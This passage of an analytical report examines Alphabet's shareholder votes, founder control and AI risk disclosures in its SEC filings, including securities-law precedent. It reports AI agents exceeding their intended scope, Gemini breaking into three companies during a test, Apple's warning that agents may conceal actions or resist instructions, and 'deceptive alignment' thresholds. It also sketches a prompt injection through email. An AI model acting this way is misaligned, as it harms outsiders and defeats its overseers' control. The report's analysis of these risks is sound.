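One possible reason is that investors would rather request information than tell directors how to organize themselves. In both 2024 and 2026, a proposal for a report on misinformation received more than twice as many votes as one on board oversight of AI. But requests for information don't always do well, since the proposal for a report on water received very little support. Some funds may also have wanted to give the new Risk and Compliance Committee time, or disliked the choice of the Audit Committee.

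Support for the oversight request has also fallen. Proposal 12 received about half as many votes as the 2024 version, on AI principles and board oversight, which received 935 million. Misinformation proposals lost a similar proportion of their support over the same period, which could mean that big investors have become less willing to back such requests generally. But support for the data-use report barely changed between 2025 and 2026, and support for equal voting has stayed near 31% for three years.

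The founders' shares may have given Alphabet the option of keeping similar proposals off the ballot for a few years. Under an SEC rule, a company may exclude a proposal if a similar one recently won less than 5% of the vote. Proposal 12 fell below that threshold only because the count includes Class B shares. Without them, it would have won 11.5%.

### Founder control as a safeguard

In opposing equal voting, Alphabet argued that founder control protects the company from short-term pressure, and credited the structure with allowing large, slow investments such as its work on AI. The same protection could also help with safety. If a model looked dangerous, Page and Brin could support a long delay and accept a fall in the share price, with no risk that angry investors would replace the board. This might be harder at a company with dispersed shareholders.

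The board, however, defended the structure for letting managers "take calculated risks in furtherance of maximizing long-term returns", not for encouraging caution. In practice, this freedom has helped Alphabet build AI faster. The company told investors in June 2026 that it expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion for the year, and by the third quarter it was spending more on capital projects than its operations brought in, as Rijo reported. Founder control also did nothing visible to protect the 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance.

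The case against founder control is that no outsider can overrule the founders if they are wrong. Together they can elect or remove any director, including the seven the board calls independent, so a director who wanted to slow a project that both founders favored would have little leverage. Shareholders can still sue over a breach of the duty of oversight, but such suits usually come after the harm and are very hard to win. Any safeguard that founder control provides also depends on two men in their fifties, whose views on AI risk investors cannot check or change.

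Equal voting would remove that dependence but would not necessarily make Alphabet more careful about AI. Control would pass largely to index funds and other institutions, and most outside votes in 2026 were cast against even a modest charter amendment on AI. Those investors might vote differently if they could decide the result. Based on the evidence so far, though, they would do more to limit the founders' power than to limit the risks of AI.

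## What Alphabet's annual reports have said about AI risk

Alphabet's shareholders have voted down proposals asking the company for more reports on AI, but federal law already requires it to describe its main risks every year in its 10-K. In early 2019, Alphabet's warning about AI was one sentence long. By October 2026, the company was telling investors that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their intended scope in testing.

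### How the warnings grew

In its 10-K for 2018, Alphabet wrote that new products using artificial intelligence and machine learning can "raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges", which might hurt its brands and revenue. Alphabet kept a version of this sentence in the *Risk Factors* section of its 10-K for 2025. It dropped the word "can", so it now states that AI products "raise" these challenges, and added "regulatory" to the list.

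By its report for 2023, Alphabet had given AI a separate risk factor, warning that its tools might harm human rights, privacy and employment. In the *Form 10-K* for 2025, this risk factor takes up about 200 words of a section about fourteen pages long. It lists dangers including harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, defamation and failures to protect children. Alphabet also admits that it "may not be able to identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arise.

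AI also appears in warnings about advertising, online content, privacy and lawsuits. The legal passages have grown longer as AI law has expanded. Alphabet lists the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, and the laws on frontier models that California and New York passed in 2025. It also counts more than 1,000 AI bills in US state legislatures that year.

A company must use its 10-Qs to tell investors about material changes to its risk factors since its last 10-K. Alphabet's changes for the first half of 2026 were mostly financial, and it added nothing about agents. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, Alphabet warned that supplying its own AI chips to customers could raise its costs, and that it had guaranteed some of the cost of other companies' data centers and power equipment. It also replaced the 10-K's phrase "an industry downturn" with "industry challenges".

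That changed in the third-quarter 10-Q, dated October 28. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported a new warning that Google's agents had already sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked for. Herrera (2026), in *Apple warns rogue AI agents could ‘conceal’ and ‘manipulate,’ causing unintended consequences*, quoted Alphabet as saying this could lead to "severe or catastrophic security and societal incidents". Alphabet had written nothing so grave about AI in the 10-K eight months earlier.

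Less than six weeks before that filing, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had broken into three companies during a hacking test. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI laboratories not to have disclosed a security lapse. The timing suggests that this incident, or similar ones at other laboratories that summer, prompted the new wording.

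### Harm to investors and harm to others

The table sorts the warnings in the 2025 10-K and its 2026 updates by kind.

| Kind of risk | What Alphabet warns could happen | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Users and society | False or harmful output, discrimination, failures to protect children, effects on human rights and jobs | Users, workers and the public, as well as the company |
| Law | Penalties under AI laws, and new uses of privacy and copyright law against its products | The company |
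| Security | Attacks that exploit AI features, or that use AI to impersonate senior managers | The company, its users and its customers |
| Competition | Rivals build better or cheaper AI, or hold patents that block Alphabet's products | The company |
| Infrastructure | Shortages of chips, power, water and land, unused capacity, payments on guarantees | The company |
| AI agents (October 2026) | Actions outside their intended scope | Society at large |

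When Alphabet names harm to others in the 10-K, it also describes the lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and brand damage that could follow, because Item 1A covers risks to an investment in the company. A product could therefore do a good deal of harm without becoming a risk factor, if the harm never led to a lawsuit, a new rule or a scandal.

The warnings about infrastructure come with by far the largest figures. The third-quarter filing listed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started, and $98.5 billion of guarantees, according to Rijo. Novinky's *Výsledky Alphabet odhalily rizika spojená s investicemi do AI* (2026), citing a Bloomberg analysis, reported that the guarantees had grown by about $23 billion in a single quarter. Investors can track these figures from quarter to quarter, but the AI risk factor in the 2025 10-K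 contains no figures, so they can't tell from it whether harmful failures are becoming more or less common.

### Severe risks missing from the 2025 report

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for several severe risks, including models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out major cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale, and models that act against their developers' intentions. Alphabet's 2025 10-K warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but not about AI helping people make weapons or developers losing control of a model. The closest it came was a reference to "unintended consequences, uses, or customization" of its AI tools.

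The company had known about these risks for some time. In its answers for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Google described an earlier version of its safety rules, which set thresholds for severe misuse and for "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Google had tightened security for three types of dangerous capability.

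On September 30, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public over safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If safety concerns can hold back the company's best product, they can affect its revenue. Alphabet could reasonably have thought before then that a catastrophe was too remote to interest investors, but that position is now harder to defend.

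The October warning about agents partly covers loss of control. It applies poorly to weapons, because the danger there is that a model will follow the instructions of a person who asks for help with a pathogen.

### What the law asks of a risk factor

An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh how likely they are and how large their effect would be, so an improbable disaster can still be material.

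The rule also calls for companies to explain how each risk affects them, and discourages generic risks that any company could list. It does not require them to estimate how likely each risk is or to publish their safety tests.

Risk factors also help protect companies from lawsuits. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a forecast that came with "meaningful cautionary statements". Even if the warnings were inadequate, investors must prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false. Alphabet invokes this law near the front of its 10-K and refers readers to its risk factors. If investors sue over AI forecasts that turn out to be too optimistic, Alphabet can cite those warnings in its defense.

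The law protects only statements about the future, so it does not protect a company that misdescribes something that has already happened. This distinction was central to the main case about Alphabet's risk factors.

### The Google+ case

In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in Google+, its social network. Since 2015 the flaw had let outside app developers see profile information users had not made public. Google fixed it but did not tell the public. The flaw may have exposed up to 500,000 accounts, and Google could not tell exactly which because it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks.

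Investors later alleged that Google's legal and policy staff wrote a memo to senior executives predicting that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest" and comparisons with Facebook, then in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused personal data. The investors also alleged that Pichai read the memo and approved a plan to keep quiet.

In its 10-K for 2017, Alphabet had warned that such flaws *could* expose user data and damage its reputation. In its 10-Qs filed in April and July 2018, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed since that 10-K. The Wall Street Journal revealed the problem that October. Alphabet's share price fell, and Google announced that it would close the consumer version of Google+.

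Rhode Island led a lawsuit on behalf of investors. A district judge dismissed it in 2020, but in June 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, revived the claims about the two quarterly reports. The court's reasoning had three main steps:

- **The statement could mislead.** A warning that something might happen can deceive investors if the company knows that it already has.
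- **The omission could be material.** Alphabet argued that it had already fixed the flaw. The court answered that the fix did not remove the danger to the company's reputation or the prospect of investigations, which the memo itself had predicted.
- **The executives plausibly knew.** The allegations about the memo supported a strong inference that Alphabet had kept the information from investors deliberately.

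The court found Alphabet's general assurances that it cared about privacy too vague to mislead anyone, and upheld the dismissal of claims based on them. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million without admitting wrongdoing, and no jury decided whether the investors' account was true.

Later decisions have left the ruling mostly intact. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit limited its reach in a case against Twitter, holding that companies need not immediately tell investors about every internal setback. A year later the court applied the original ruling's reasoning to Facebook, which had described misuse of its users' data as a possibility after Cambridge Analytica had already obtained the data. The court held that investors did not have to show that the misuse was already hurting Facebook's business when the company issued the warning. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook decision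 but dismissed the appeal in November 2024, after hearing arguments, without ruling on it.

Another Supreme Court decision, *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), mattered more. It held that under the main antifraud rule, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence, even when a regulation required the company to speak. The Google+ claims fit within that limit because Alphabet had spoken about data flaws and allegedly left out the most important part. But a company has less to fear from private investors if it says nothing about a danger than if it describes the danger badly. The SEC can still take action over the missing disclosure.

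### Applying the ruling to an AI model

Suppose Google finds in January that strangers can hide instructions in an email to trick a Gemini agent into forwarding a user's private messages, and that people have been exploiting the flaw for months. Google fixes it, and managers warn Pichai in writing that disclosure would bring investigations. Nobody tells the public. In April, Alphabet reports no material change to its risk factors.

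This would resemble the Google+ case. Investors would argue that Alphabet had described AI security threats as a possibility even though it knew of real victims, and the written warning would help them show intent. They would still need to prove that the flaw mattered to investors and that the share price fell because the truth came out.

In its 2025 10-K, Alphabet says of security failures that "such incidents have occurred in the past". It adds that several related issues might prove material together even if none was material alone. Alphabet's lawyers could defend this wording more easily than the wording they had in 2018. A court might accept it as fair warning of ordinary bugs, but would probably be less willing to if executives had one large, recent incident in mind when they approved the text.

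Suppose instead that testers find a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Google keeps it in the laboratory. Nobody has been hurt, so a warning that AI *may* cause harm is still accurate. Investors would have a much weaker case unless the finding had already affected the business, for example by causing a long delay to an important product. Securities law would therefore put the least pressure on Google to disclose a dangerous capability at this early stage, when disclosure could be most useful to people other than investors.

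Gemini's break-ins at three companies fall between these examples because they happened during a test but affected outsiders. Whether Alphabet should have updated its risk factors sooner depends on how serious the break-ins were and when its managers learned of them. By October, the company had at least told investors about behavior it had "observed", which is much safer legally than presenting that behavior as only a possibility.

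### How Alphabet compares with other companies

The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, at 38%.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, a 2025 study by Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, examined more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. The 2024 figure is lower than the Conference Board's, partly because the sample includes many small companies and stops a year earlier. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. Many disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

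Alphabet's 2025 AI risk factor fits this description. Apart from the brand names, most of it could appear unchanged in another AI developer's 10-K. The October update is more specific, and Herrera judged it more pointed about the consequences than Apple's new warning of November 3. Apple described in more detail how agents might misbehave, for instance by resisting instructions or trying to "conceal actions", but it presented this behavior as a possibility.

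Anthropic went further in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which became public in October 2026. According to Herrera, it disclosed incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, which shows that an AI developer can quantify misuse. A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces stricter liability for what it writes, which may partly explain why Anthropic disclosed more.

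### The SEC's position

The SEC has mostly applied its general disclosure rules to AI. In 2024, the official who then ran its reviews of company filings said staff would look at whether a company clearly explained what it meant by "AI" and tailored its AI disclosures to its own business. In March 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had overstated their use of AI.

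In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which can recommend rules but not make them, proposed that companies also define AI, describe any board oversight of its use, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The description of board oversight would have covered much of what Alphabet's shareholders were asking about. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was skeptical and argued that the agency should not write new requirements for each new technology when its existing rules already covered material risks.

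### Whether the warnings are worth anything

Critics call risk factors boilerplate, and that is largely true of Alphabet's 2025 text. Lawyers have good reason to mention each kind of harm, since adding one to the list takes almost no effort and may defeat a lawsuit later. They gain little by saying which harms worry the company's engineers.

The warnings create a public record and can expose Alphabet to liability, as the Google+ settlement shows, but that liability mainly protects investors. Google settled a separate case brought by users whose data the flaw may have exposed for $7.5 million, about a fiftieth of what shareholders received. Alphabet can also lower its legal risk by adding an admission that incidents have happened, with little detail about any of them.

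Alphabet must update its risk factors every quarter, so the public can see how its warnings have changed. In February 2026 it used general language about "unintended consequences", and in October it warned of catastrophic incidents. The October warning could also help shareholders who sue over the duty of oversight. If Alphabet repeats it in its next 10-K, the three directors responsible for reviewing the company's risk disclosures would find it hard to claim that they had not been told of the risk.
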